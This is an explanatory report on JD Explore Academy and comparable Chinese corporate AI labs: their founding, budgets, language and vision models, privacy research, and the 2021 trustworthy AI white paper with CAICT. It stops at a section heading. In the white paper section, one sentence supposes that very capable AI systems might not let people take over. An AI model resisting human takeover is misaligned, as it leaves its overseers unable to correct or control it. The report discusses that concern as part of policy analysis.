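# JD Explore Academy among Chinese corporate AI research labs

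## How Chinese technology companies built research labs, up to 2020

JD Explore Academy (京东探索研究院) is a research institute of JD.com, China's second-largest online retailer. JD announced it in November 2020 to do long-term research in artificial intelligence, quantum computing and a few other fields. JD is one of the few retailers that come up in discussions of AI safety, because in July 2021 the academy wrote a white paper on "trustworthy AI" with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. The paper was an early Chinese text on the subject backed by a government body.

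Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba had all set up AI labs three to seven years before JD founded JD Explore Academy. JD also already had an AI research institute, dating from 2017, which is easy to confuse with the academy.

### Trustworthy AI, frontier AI safety and three Chinese bodies

An AI system is trustworthy, in the sense of the white paper's title, if it meets a list of requirements, typically that it works reliably, its outputs can be explained, it protects personal data, it treats groups of people fairly, and somebody is accountable for any damage it causes. Bowen Zhou, who ran JD's technology strategy, proposed his own list in 2019. *In-Depth Report* (Yang, 2021), a profile on JD's corporate blog, gives its six items as fairness, accountability, value alignment, robustness, reproducibility and explainability. All six apply equally to a shop's face-recognition gate and a chatbot.

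Frontier AI safety covers fewer systems than trustworthy AI does, and much worse outcomes. People who work on it want to know whether the most capable general-purpose models could help somebody build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and whether humans could lose control of such models. A model can have one kind of problem without the other. A loan-scoring model that discriminates against women is untrustworthy but won't help anyone make a weapon. A chatbot could be unbiased and careful with personal data and still give competent help to someone culturing a pathogen. The two subjects overlap somewhat in robustness, since a model that drops its safeguards when a user words a request cleverly is a problem for both. Both also include "value alignment", but Zhou listed it under social responsibility, with fairness and accountability, and used the words "massive technical challenges"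 only for the other three items. Most frontier safety researchers would call alignment an unsolved technical problem. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the title of a Chinese document often doesn't make clear which is meant.

CAICT is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its experts often explain the ministry's views and contribute to legislation, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late 2024 survey of Chinese institutions that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes. CAICT has tested companies' AI systems since 2018, and since 2021 it has run a testing programme called "trustworthy AI". Much of that programme measured how useful products were, such as how well they translated, and according to the survey it has limited relevance to safety. CAICT is not a regulator, and companies probably submit to its tests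 in good part because a good score helps them sell their products.

CAICT also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which had more than 500 members as of 2021, most of them large companies that don't specialise in AI. The alliance can collect good practices and invite its members to sign voluntary pledges. According to the survey, leading it still probably gives CAICT strong influence over the industry.

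TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards within China's official standards organisation, comes closest of these bodies to writing rules. Its AI risk framework of September 2024 is voluntary, and lists bias and misinformation alongside biological weapons and loss of control. Its standard for generative AI services is stricter, and providers are to test their models' outputs for bias, privacy violations and political content. By late 2024 the committee was turning this standard into a more authoritative national one. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that the first draft of the national version omitted deception by AI and the production of biological weapons, which an early draft of the original standard had mentioned as "long-term risks".

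### Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba

The search company Baidu was the first of these companies to build a research lab. Baidu (2014) dates its Institute of Deep Learning to 2013, although MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014) reports that the researcher Kai Yu opened his Beijing lab in mid-2012. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was then just starting to beat older methods at recognising speech and images. In May 2014 Baidu combined the institute, a big-data lab in Beijing and a new AI lab in Silicon Valley into one organisation, Baidu Research. It hired Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded Google's deep-learning team, as head of Baidu Research and the company's chief scientist.

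Baidu's release contains no budget, but the press reported $300 million, which MIT Technology Review describes as five years of funding for the Silicon Valley lab and a development office on the same floor. Reports of the planned staff differ, probably because they count different things. Time's *Chinese Search Giant Baidu Moves Into Google's Backyard* gives 200 people for the whole centre, and *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014) gives 200 as the upper limit. Ng aimed to have 70 researchers and engineers in the lab by the end of 2015.

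Spread evenly over five years, Baidu's new $300 million comes to $15 million a quarter. That is about 7% of the $204 million the company spent on research and development in the first quarter of 2014, according to Shine's *Baidu sets up research lab in Silicon Valley*.

Yu said the Silicon Valley lab would target "fundamental technology", but Baidu also had a business reason to expand its research before it hired Ng. It had used deep learning in voice search since November 2012, cutting errors by a quarter, and also used it to choose which advertisements to show. The chief executive, Robin Li, told investors in April 2014 that the technology had helped to lift profits.

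Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, founded Tencent AI Lab in April 2016 but said little about it publicly until March 2017, when it named Tong Zhang as director. Zhang, a machine-learning theorist, had run Baidu's big-data lab. Ng had resigned from Baidu shortly before the appointment. Tencent (2017) reported that the lab had more than 50 scientists and more than 200 engineers who turned results into applications. These figures counted existing staff, so they are firmer than the other companies' hiring targets. A Seattle branch was to add about 20 people, according to Fortune's *Chinese Social Media Giant Tencent Steps Up Its A.I. Push* (2017). Tencent announced no budget.

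The lab worked on machine learning, computer vision, speech recognition and natural language processing, and Tencent said that over a hundred of its products used the results. Xing Yao, the Tencent vice-president who started the lab, told the trade publication Synced that it resembled a combination of two Facebook departments, one for basic research and one for applied machine learning. In the same article, *Interview with Tencent AI Lab* (2017), Zhang said the lab did basic research and built tools for Tencent's products. The lab had four engineers for every scientist, so the product work was the larger part.

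On 11 October 2017 the e-commerce group Alibaba launched DAMO Academy, whose name stands for "discovery, adventure, momentum and outlook". The company planned to open seven labs at first, in Beijing, Hangzhou, San Mateo, Bellevue, Moscow, Tel Aviv and Singapore, and to hire 100 researchers. The labs would study data intelligence, the internet of things, financial technology, quantum computing and human-machine interaction. Alibaba's chief technology officer, Jeff Zhang, was to head the academy, and its advisory board included the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan and the complexity theorist Avi Wigderson.

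Alibaba (2017) wrote that "the company expects to invest" more than $15 billion in research and development over three years, "with the setup of the Academy". That is a forecast for the whole group, which already employed about 25,000 engineers and scientists. Much of the press understandably took it for the academy's budget. Yicai Global's *Alibaba to Splash USD15 Billion on Its Newly Founded Global Research Institute* (2017) attributes that version to Jeff Zhang. *Solving problems of the future* (Guo, 2017) reports that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, called the money initial funding for DAMO and said the institute would have to turn a profit afterwards.

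The group-wide reading is much more plausible, because $5 billion a year for an academy that was looking for 100 researchers would be $50 million a year per researcher. The promise was large even for the group. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba launches $15B global research initiative to explore emerging tech* (2017) cites data from the broadcaster CNBC that put the $15 billion at over twice Alibaba's engineering spending in its previous three fiscal years. There seems to be no later public figure for what Alibaba spent on DAMO or what Baidu spent in Silicon Valley, so both sums should be treated only as announcements.

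### JD's first AI research institute

JD came to AI after Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. In November 2017 China's science ministry named those three among the first companies chosen to lead the country's AI development, as South China Morning Post's *China's battle for top AI talent heats up* reports. JD joined this "national team" in August 2019, for its work on supply chains.

Zhou joined JD in September 2017 after more than a decade at IBM, where he had been chief scientist of the Watson group. According to Chen's *Late to the race, Chinese retailer JD.com sees artificial intelligence as central*, Zhou reported directly to JD's founder, Richard Liu, and planned to spend the following year recruiting. His later faculty page at Tsinghua University, *Bowen Zhou*, lists him as founding dean of the JD AI Research Institute. But some months into the job, Zhou was still telling Chen that JD might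 set up AI research centres, so 2017 may be when he was appointed rather than when a lab began operating.

JD seems to have published neither a budget nor a headcount for the institute, but it did name researchers it hired. Besides Zhou, they included Bo Liefeng from Amazon, the data-mining researcher Pei Jian from Simon Fraser University and, according to Yicai Global's *Ex-Microsoft AI Scientist Jumps Aboard Chinese Online Retailer JD.Com*, a former head of Microsoft's Deep Learning Technology Center. The institute's research fields were much the same as Tencent's. In April 2018 Zhou's team opened NeuHub, a platform that offered language processing, speech recognition, computer vision and machine learning to JD's own businesses and to outside developers.

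Yuchuan Wang's 2020 company profile of Zhou reports that he and his team had published over 130 papers in leading AI conferences and journals and had 12 wins in international competitions. KrASIA's *Tencent Establishes Robotics X Lab, Mapping out Plan for Tencent AI Lab* reports that Tencent AI Lab had over 100 papers by the time the company added a second lab, for robotics. Both counts come from the companies and are weak evidence of quality, but JD's institute was evidently doing real research.

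Its head, Zhou, also became chair of JD's new Technology Committee in December 2019. In March 2020 JD made the division he ran, JD Cloud & AI, its fourth core business, alongside retail and logistics. He was now responsible for selling cloud services as well as directing research. He summed up the company's technology strategy as "ABCDE", for AI, big data, cloud, devices and exploration. Under exploration, Wang mentions a plan for an "exploration research institute" where scientists from around the world could work with JD.

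### The launch of JD Explore Academy

That plan became JD Explore Academy. Zhou and other executives unveiled it on 25 November 2020 at JDDiscovery, the company's annual technology conference in Beijing. The main announcements that day were a retail cloud service, a supply-chain platform, a customer-service system and software for running cities. The company's notice, *JD Unveils Four New Enterprise-Level Products*, mentions the academy only near the end. According to China Banking News (2020), Chinese state media compared the academy with Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, and with Google X.

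The academy was to have six fields, which China Banking News lists as artificial intelligence, quantum computing, data science, decentralised computing, ethics, and science and the arts. Other lists, including JD's own, add "engineering and management", which makes seven unless "data science, engineering and management" is a single field. JD wanted at least three leading international scientists in each field within three years, or at least 18 in total.

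JD's announcement gave no budget for the academy. Synced's *JD.com Set Up JD Exploration Research Institute* (2020) reports that JD spent about $2 billion on research and development over three quarters and employed more than 18,000 people in it, but these figures are for the whole company and don't show the academy's share.

The academy also opened without a director. Judging by the date of a company *Photo Gallery* (2021), JD filled the post in the second week of March 2021 with Dacheng Tao, a machine-learning and computer-vision researcher with ties to the University of Sydney. Tsinghua University's *Dacheng Tao* also lists him as vice-president of JD.com. Yang writes that the academy would seek disruptive technologies "from the basic theoretical level", but the notice of Tao's appointment says he would lead a team to find AI applications that would drive JD's business.

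| Lab | Founded | Staff | Money announced | First head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baidu Research | 2014 (deep learning institute: 2013) | 70 sought for the Silicon Valley lab, up to 200 for the centre | $300 million over five years, Silicon Valley only | Andrew Ng, chief scientist |
| Tencent AI Lab | April 2016 | over 50 scientists and 200 engineers in place by 2017 | no figure | Tong Zhang, named March 2017 |
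| Alibaba DAMO Academy | October 2017 | 100 researchers sought | over $15 billion in three years, most likely group-wide | Jeff Zhang, chief technology officer |
| JD AI research institute | 2017 | no figure | no figure | Bowen Zhou, reporting to the founder |
| JD Explore Academy | November 2020 | at least 18 leading scientists sought | no figure | Dacheng Tao, named March 2021 |

The academy planned for 18 leading scientists, the smallest target among the labs for which a figure is available. That number is not directly comparable with Alibaba's 100 researchers, because the scientists would have brought teams with them. The academy's planned research was broader than that of Baidu or Tencent, which had kept to AI and data, and resembled that of Alibaba's DAMO, which also included quantum computing. Jack Ma had demanded that DAMO pay for itself, but nobody at JD asked the same of the academy.

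Ethics was the only one of JD's fields without a precedent. The founding announcements of Baidu Research, Tencent AI Lab and DAMO Academy don't mention it, and the closest topic they list is network security, at DAMO. JD may have included ethics partly because it launched its academy three years after DAMO, and probably partly because of Zhou, who had been promoting his six principles since 2019. It is harder to tell how much JD meant by the term. Its notice calls the field "scientific research ethics", which ordinarily refers to how scientists conduct their studies, a much narrower subject than how AI systems affect the people who use them.

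## Research output and changes of direction, 2021 to 2026

Under Dacheng Tao, JD Explore Academy did well by the standards of academic AI labs in 2021 and 2022. Its language models reached the top of two well-known leaderboards, and its Trustworthy AI group published papers at the main machine-learning conferences. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, JD, like most big Chinese technology companies, turned to large language models. By 2026 the company was presenting AI mainly as a way to run shops, warehouses and robots, and the people who had shaped the academy's early research had left.

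### Vega and ViTAE

The academy's main language models were the Vega series. Vega v1 had 1.3 billion parameters, the values set during training. The academy entered it on GLUE, a set of nine English comprehension tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that Vega v1 led the table on 1 January 2022 with an average score of 91.3, ahead of Microsoft's Turing NLR v5 at 91.2, Baidu's ERNIE at 91.1 and the human baseline of 87.1.

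Most models of this type trained by predicting blanked-out words, so they learned from only about 15% of positions. The Vega team instead shuffled 10% of the words in each sentence, swapped another 5% for random ones, and trained the model to label every word as shuffled, swapped or untouched, which made training more efficient. For WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, the team also had the model label the test questions and then train on its own labels, without the correct answers. This mostly helps on leaderboards, because a model in ordinary use can't train on the questions in advance. Vega v1 scored 97.9 on WNLI. With ERNIE's score of 95.9, its average would have been about the same as ERNIE's.

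Zhong and colleagues also write that Vega v1 was the first model to beat humans on WNLI. Their own results contradict this, since a rival model in their table scored 96.6, above the human score of 95.9.

Vega v2, with 6 billion parameters, took first place on SuperGLUE, a harder set of eight tests, on 8 October 2022, again with an average of 91.3. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) lists averages of 91.2 for Google's ST-MoE-32B, 90.6 for ERNIE 3.0, 90.4 for Google's PaLM and 89.8 for humans. PaLM had 90 times as many parameters as Vega v2.

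The team's new method was to find the words a trained model still got wrong and train on those. To find them, the team fed the model its training sentences again, with nothing hidden, and had it predict every word. Where one sentence called Thomas Edison "an American inventor", the model gave "excellent" a probability of 0.44 and "American" 0.40, because it was relying on the neighbouring words and had not learned the fact. The team then masked such words and trained the model towards a blend of the correct word and the model's own predictions from the full sentence, so that it wouldn't unlearn other reasonable answers. Vega v2 set records on four of the eight tests. All four had relatively little training data, and one had only 250 training examples.

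The academy seems to have had enough hardware. It trained both models on 320 Nvidia A100 chips, and the first phase of Vega v2 took 30 days, or 9,600 chip-days. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) lists 512 chips for 10 days, or 5,120 chip-days, for Alibaba's M6-10T, and those were older V100s.

It is less clear how much the scores reflect understanding. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that language models pass such tests by using superficial cues. Many models, for example, answer "contradiction" whenever a sentence contains "never" or "no". One study in the review found that models were insensitive to word order across all of GLUE. In another, BERT-base, a standard model of the time, lost more than 20% of its accuracy on data unlike its training data.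 The review offers one of the better arguments for discounting Vega's results, and Fengxiang He, who co-wrote it, worked at JD Explore Academy.

The academy's ViTAE series of vision models is based on transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence, so it needs a great deal of data to learn that neighbouring pixels belong together and that the same object can appear at different sizes. To address this, *ViTAE* (2021) builds both facts into the network by adding convolutions, the local filters of older vision models. In *ViTAEv2*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) scaled the design up to 644 million parameters and reached 88.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, without private training data. They called this the best result so far.

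### What the Trustworthy AI group worked on

JD Explore Academy's job advertisement *Research Scientist* lists four fields for the Trustworthy AI group: deep learning theory and explainability, privacy, AI ethics, and "AI + X", which presumably means applications. Applicants were to write to Fengxiang He. They needed a degree in mathematics, computer science or a similar subject and at least two papers as leading author in top conferences and journals. The academy preferred candidates with medals from mathematics competitions and didn't ask for a background in ethics.

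Two of the group's papers appeared at the 2022 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), both about personal data. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) tried to stop companies from training models on photographs collected without permission. Earlier researchers had found that adding faint noise to an image could make a network behave as if it had nothing left to learn from that image. But this protection failed against adversarial training, in which the trainer deliberately distorts the images to make the model more robust.

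Fu and colleagues therefore designed noise that anticipates the distortion. For an image *x* with label *y*, their method solves

min over *θ*, min over *u*, max over *a* of loss(*f*(*x* + *u* + *a*), *y*)

where *θ* stands for the parameters of the network *f*, *u* is the protective noise and *a* is the trainer's distortion, both kept small. The solution is noise that keeps the loss low even after the worst distortion the trainer could add. The method also averages over changes such as cropping, because without that step the protection disappeared.

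They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Under the strongest adversarial training they tried, a model reached 89.5% accuracy when trained on clean images, 88.6% with the older noise on every image, and 48.2% with the new noise. The new noise was a large improvement, although the model still did much better than the 10% expected from random guessing. The method also needs most people to take part, so one person who treats their own photos would probably gain little. When only a fifth of the images carried the noise, a model under weaker adversarial training reached 92.4%, the same as with no protection.

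*Knowledge Removal in Sampling-based Bayesian Inference* (Fu, He and Tao, 2022), the other ICLR paper, is about what to do when someone asks a company to delete their data after a model has learned from it. Retraining the model from scratch is safe but takes a lot of computation. Fu, He and Tao studied models that hold many sampled settings of their parameters instead of a single one. They defined a deletion as good to within *ε* if the model's distribution after deletion differs from the one retraining would give by at most *ε* in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

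Their algorithm estimates how far the deleted data shifted the parameters and subtracts that shift from every sample. They proved that this meets their definition, but the proof assumes that the loss function curves upwards in every direction near the solution, a condition that large neural networks generally don't satisfy. They acknowledge that a simple shift can't exactly reproduce a retrained model. In their experiments, the algorithm worked well on synthetic clusters and on Bayesian neural networks trained on real data.

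Fengxiang He's publications from these years also include *Benefits of Permutation-Equivariance in Auction Mechanisms* (2022), which has little to do with safety. It proves that an auction which ignores the order of bidders and items reduces how much bidders can gain from lying, on average, without changing expected revenue. The papers selected on He's web page include none on AI ethics from 2021 to 2023. The group did mathematical research on trustworthy AI, mostly on privacy and why networks generalise. None of these papers deals with dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

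### Counting papers

There seems to be no published count of papers at major conferences that covers the academy or separates it from the rest of JD, so its output is hard to compare with that of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. The totals that JD and Tencent gave for their earlier labs cover different years.

A count would also depend heavily on its method, because Tao held a post at the University of Sydney while he ran the academy. ViTAEv2 has four authors. Three list only Sydney as their affiliation, and Tao lists both JD and Sydney. Under full counting, JD and Sydney each get credit for one paper. Under fractional counting, each author is worth a quarter of a paper and Tao's quarter is split evenly between his two institutions, so JD gets 0.125 and Sydney gets 0.875. The Australian Research Council also supported the three Sydney authors, so the fractional count is closer to who did and paid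 for the work.

The method can even decide which institution comes out ahead:

| Paper | Authors | JD, full | JD, fractional | Sydney, full | Sydney, fractional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vega v2 | 14 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.07 |
| ViTAEv2 | 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Robust Unlearnable Examples | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledge Removal | 3 | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Shortcut Learning | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
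| Total | | 5 | 1.61 | 4 | 1.98 |

JD leads by five papers to four under full counting but trails under fractional counting. Five papers are far too few to measure the academy's output, but the choice of counting method would also affect the result for any longer list of Tao's papers. The affiliations themselves are somewhat arbitrary, since Tao and the lead author, Shaopeng Fu, listed only JD on one of the two ICLR papers and only Sydney on the other.

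Ding and Xiao studied 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, chosen for their size and computing power. Alibaba developed or co-developed seven of them and Baidu four, counting shared models once for each developer. JD and Tencent had none. JD's Vega v2 was left out although it was larger than several models on the list, probably because it had attracted little attention outside its leaderboard.

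### Departures and ChatRhino

Bowen Zhou, who had planned the academy, left JD in November 2021, about eight months after Tao arrived. According to Tsinghua University, Zhou founded the company Frontis.ai the following month. Xu (2022) reports in *Former Head of JD.Com's AI Research Institute Becomes Professor at Tsinghua University* that Tsinghua appointed him a tenured professor in May 2022. He has directed the Shanghai AI Lab since April 2024.

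Tao's departure is much harder to date. JD publicised his arrival but doesn't seem to have announced when or why he left. The Vega v2 report of December 2022 still gives JD as his affiliation. *Tao Dacheng*, a biography from the World Academy of Sciences (TWAS), still called him director of JD Explore Academy in 2025, but such pages are often out of date. By August 2025, He Xiaodong was the academy's dean, according to Taibo's *Yan Zhijie, former head of Alibaba Tongyi Voice, joined JD Exploration Research* (2025). Tao therefore probably stepped down between December 2022 and August 2025.

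Fengxiang He left too, for the University of Edinburgh. *Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lists him as an Edinburgh author and has no JD authors. The paper is about making classifiers treat groups equally, and such fairness is one of the usual requirements of trustworthy AI.

Vega could classify sentences and fill in gaps, but it was not built to write long answers as ChatGPT does. JD presented its own large language model, ChatRhino, on 13 July 2023. Fan (2023), in *JD enters China's AI race*, reports that JD planned to use ChatRhino in its main businesses that year and offer it to other companies in the first half of 2024. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had already presented their own models, and China had at least 79 large language models by May 2023.

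Cao Peng explained ChatRhino's strategy. He chaired JD's technology committee and ran JD Cloud, much the same jobs Zhou had held. Fan's article doesn't mention the academy. This is weak evidence about who built the model, but JD was clearly presenting ChatRhino as a business product.

### Qwen, Hunyuan and ERNIE

Alibaba's work on large models also moved away from its research academy, DAMO, which had released M6. The company's later success came from Qwen, which a team in its cloud division first released in April 2023 and opened to outside developers that summer. Qwen's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and adapt them. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Qwen passed Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Qwen3 had 177 contributors, about a third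 as many as Llama 3, according to the newsletter Interconnects.

Baidu started earlier but was less consistent. An English version of ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE in 2021, more than a year before Vega v2, and its 260-billion-parameter successor was the largest Chinese model of its type at the time. Baidu's chief executive argued for keeping models closed, but in June 2025 the company released the weights of ERNIE 4.5.

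In early 2025 Tencent put a model from a competitor, the start-up DeepSeek, into its chatbot Yuanbao and paused training of its own Hunyuan model, according to Caixin Global's *Cover Story* (2025). That detail comes from an AI-generated digest attached to the article, so it should be treated with some caution. Interconnects associates Hunyuan mainly with video and 3D models and criticises the strict licences on its language models.

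### The academy since 2025, and where JD stands

JD kept the academy and was still hiring for it. In August 2025 Taibo, citing unnamed sources, reported that Yan Zhijie, the former head of Alibaba's Tongyi voice team, had joined to run a voice laboratory under He Xiaodong. The next month JD's chief executive, Xu Ran, said that its founder, Liu Qiangdong (Richard Liu), had become director of the "JD Research Institute", according to GMT8 Press' *JD CEO Xu Ran* (2025).

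That institute is probably the academy. If so, the founder took over a lab that had a dean just a few weeks earlier. He Xiaodong may have stayed on to run it day to day. The appointment is plausible, but GMT8 Press is a small news service and no major outlet seems to have confirmed its report.

The academy's planned work is better documented. On 14 November 2025 JD and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) set up a joint laboratory. GMT8 Press's *JD and Hong Kong University of Science and Technology establish joint laboratory* (2025) names the academy, JD Logistics and an HKUST robotics institute as the partners responsible. HKUST's statement confirms the laboratory but mentions only JD.com. The statement lists seven research areas, including navigation for warehouse robots, robotic arms that can handle awkward products, and disease prediction from JD's health data. None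 is about safety, privacy or ethics, although disease prediction would need the kind of health records that the academy's earlier privacy research was meant to protect.

JD went further in this direction in September 2026, when it showed its JoyAI models at the JDDiscovery conference. The models cover speech, images, video and robots, and the newest, JoyAI-Echo WM, generates virtual environments that users can explore. JD also planned to collect more than 10 million hours of video of human activity within two years to train robots. Research papers had been the academy's main public results in 2022, but Cao Peng told the conference that JD's AI had been refined "order by order" and did not come only from papers.

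The JoyAI models are difficult to judge from outside JD because there seems to be no independent ranking from 2026 that compares them with other general-purpose Chinese models. JD releases some of them openly. In July 2026, its Hugging Face page, JD Open Source, included models for editing images and for interacting with visual input.

JD was well behind in 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce a list of the 25 highest-scoring open models on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, as of 4 December 2025. Alibaba had nine of them and JD, Tencent and Baidu had none, though Baidu's best model shared first place in the wider ranking that included closed models. That summer, Interconnects ranked 19 Chinese labs by the quality and quantity of their open releases. It put Alibaba's Qwen in the top group with DeepSeek, Tencent two groups lower, and Baidu one group below Tencent, and it left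 JD out. Neither list would include a good model that JD kept for its own use. JD's line of business doesn't easily explain its position, since the delivery company Meituan had a model in the top eight.

JD's investment is just as hard to compare, because the company doesn't seem to have published what it spends on AI research or on the academy. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan ($52.9 billion) for AI and cloud computing over three years, or about 32 billion yuan a quarter. Tencent's capital spending reached 39 billion yuan in the last quarter of 2024, as it hurried to buy chips. Both figures come from the Caixin digest, and Tencent's covers more than AI. The nearest JD figure is the 10 billion yuan in "resources" that its retail arm has promised by 2028 to help robot brands sell their products, which is mostly a sales programme.

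## The trustworthy AI white paper and the partnership with CAICT, 2021 to 2023

JD executives were promoting trustworthy AI before the academy existed. In *Trustworthy AI*, a post on JD's corporate blog, Zhou (2020) presented his six dimensions of trustworthy AI, including value alignment, as already agreed on by the international community. People who study advanced AI usually use the term to mean getting a system to pursue its designers' intended goals. Zhou mentioned value alignment in connection with JD's customer-service chatbots, so he probably meant something more modest, such as treating customers decently. He thought AI was still "a long way off from reaching AI supremacy".

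Zhou wanted regulation but was in no hurry for it. He pointed out that Ford began making the Model T in 1908 and that the United States did not regulate seat belts until about 60 years later, and argued that people benefited from cars in those years. This is an odd example for an article about trust, because many people also died in cars during that time. His list also left out privacy, which is surprising for an online retailer. On 24 November 2020, the day before JD announced the academy, he gave the same six items at a conference in Wuzhen, according to Sina Technology's *京东周伯文谈AI挑战* (2020).

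### The 2021 white paper

The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* was the first known product of the academy's partnership with CAICT. It came out in July 2021 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, about four months after Dacheng Tao took over the academy. The preface begins with Xi Jinping's 2018 call for secure, reliable and controllable AI, followed by the principles the G20 countries adopted in 2019. CAICT and the academy wanted to turn such principles into engineering practice.

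They gave trustworthy AI five characteristics: it should be reliable and controllable, be transparent and explainable, protect data, have someone clearly responsible for it, and be diverse and inclusive. *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang, 2023), a set of CAICT slides, sets out what companies should do about each characteristic when they design, test and run a system. A company that applied this framework to a delivery robot would design it so that a person could take over, and train it on data from many kinds of street. The company would also test the robot for robustness and fairness, keep logs that help show who was at fault in an accident, and have a procedure for compensating anyone the robot hit.

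Human takeover is the item in the framework closest to frontier AI safety. But it assumes the system will let people take over, and researchers who worry about loss of control doubt that very capable systems would.

### Federated learning and differential privacy

CAICT and the academy recommended wider use of federated learning and differential privacy. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the white paper, describes the aim as helping AI systems withstand cyberattacks. However, both methods mainly protect privacy, and neither would stop a hacker from breaking into a system.

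Federated learning lets several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Suppose two hospitals do this. A server sends both the same starting model. Each hospital trains it on its own patient records and returns only the new parameters. The server averages these, giving more weight to the hospital with more records, and sends the result out for another round. If a hospital with 3,000 records returns 0.8 for some parameter and a hospital with 1,000 records returns 0.4, the new value is (3,000 × 0.8 + 1,000 × 0.4) / 4,000 = 0.7. But the parameters can still reveal something about the records, and a dishonest participant can return parameters that sabotage the model.

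Differential privacy limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. A randomised procedure *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record, and any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

A smaller *ε* means more privacy. At *ε* = 0 the output doesn't depend on the data at all, so it is perfectly private but useless.

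Suppose a shop wants to know how many of its customers have diabetes. Each customer secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the customer tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Customers with diabetes then answer "yes" 75% of the time, and the others do so 25% of the time. A customer's true condition changes the probability of either answer by a factor of 3, so *ε* = ln 3, or about 1.1.

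If 20% of customers have diabetes, a "yes" raises the probability that a customer has it to only 43%. But the shop can expect about 3,500 "yes" answers from 10,000 customers, and can estimate the true rate as (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.2. This estimate will usually be right to within two percentage points. With only 100 customers it could easily be off by 10 or more, so the method suits companies with a lot of data, such as JD.

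### Legislation, insurance and general AI

The white paper's proposals for policymakers include more Chinese legislation on trustworthy AI, commercial insurance for AI, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

The insurance proposal would give companies that want cover a financial reason to let somebody test their systems, because an insurer has to estimate how often a product will fail and how much damage it will do.

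The advice on AGI is the part of the paper most relevant to frontier AI safety. CAICT and the academy gave it more than a year before ChatGPT's release, when few companies anywhere were giving such advice. But caution about AGI isn't one of the five characteristics, so a company could have all five while ignoring the advice.

### The JD survey and the problem of measurement

Eight researchers with JD email addresses, including Zhou, wrote a separate and more technical guide, *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021). It reviews methods for every stage of an AI product's life, from collecting data to auditing the finished system. It also discusses eight requirements and stresses that these can conflict. For example, a detailed explanation of a model's decision may reveal private data.

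The survey doesn't seem to be the academy's work. In the journal version, *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2023), none of the eight authors lists JD Explore Academy as an affiliation. Four list JD Technology, and the other four list Amazon, Walmart, Tsinghua University or Zhou's start-up Frontis.ai. The affiliations of those who had left JD are weak evidence of where they worked in 2021, but JD evidently had at least two groups writing about trustworthy AI, and they used different definitions.

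*More responsible, trustworthy technology called for* (He, 2021), a China Daily article, reports that Tao gave his own, shorter list at WAIC: stability, explainability, privacy protection and fairness. Tao said the first task was to find ways to quantify all four.

| Requirement | Zhou, 2020 | White paper, 2021 | Tao, 2021 | JD survey, 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness, reliability or stability | yes | yes | yes | yes |
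| Explainability or transparency | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fairness or inclusiveness | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Accountability | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Privacy or data protection | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Reproducibility | yes | no | no | yes |
| Generalisation to new data | no | no | no | yes |
| Value alignment | yes | no | no | in a look-up table only |

Value alignment, the item on Zhou's list that matters most for frontier AI safety, is missing from the white paper's five characteristics. Li and colleagues kept it only in a table that matches requirements to methods. The methods they list for it include human intervention, monitoring for misuse and auditing, all of which apply once a system exists. They list none under data preparation or algorithm design, whereas most alignment researchers try to change how a model is trained.

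The survey also shows why Tao's first task was hard. It defines fairness in three ways, using hiring as an example. Under independence, a company hires the same share of men and women. Under separation, it hires the same share of qualified men and qualified women. Under sufficiency, the men and women it hires are equally likely to be qualified.

These definitions can't always be satisfied at the same time. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A company that hires exactly the qualified applicants satisfies separation and sufficiency but fails independence, because it hires 60% of the men and 40% of the women. To hire 50 of each, it would have to reject ten qualified men and hire ten unqualified women. Anyone who writes a fairness test therefore has to choose a definition first, and the phrase "diversity and inclusiveness" doesn't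 determine which one to choose.

### CAICT's tests

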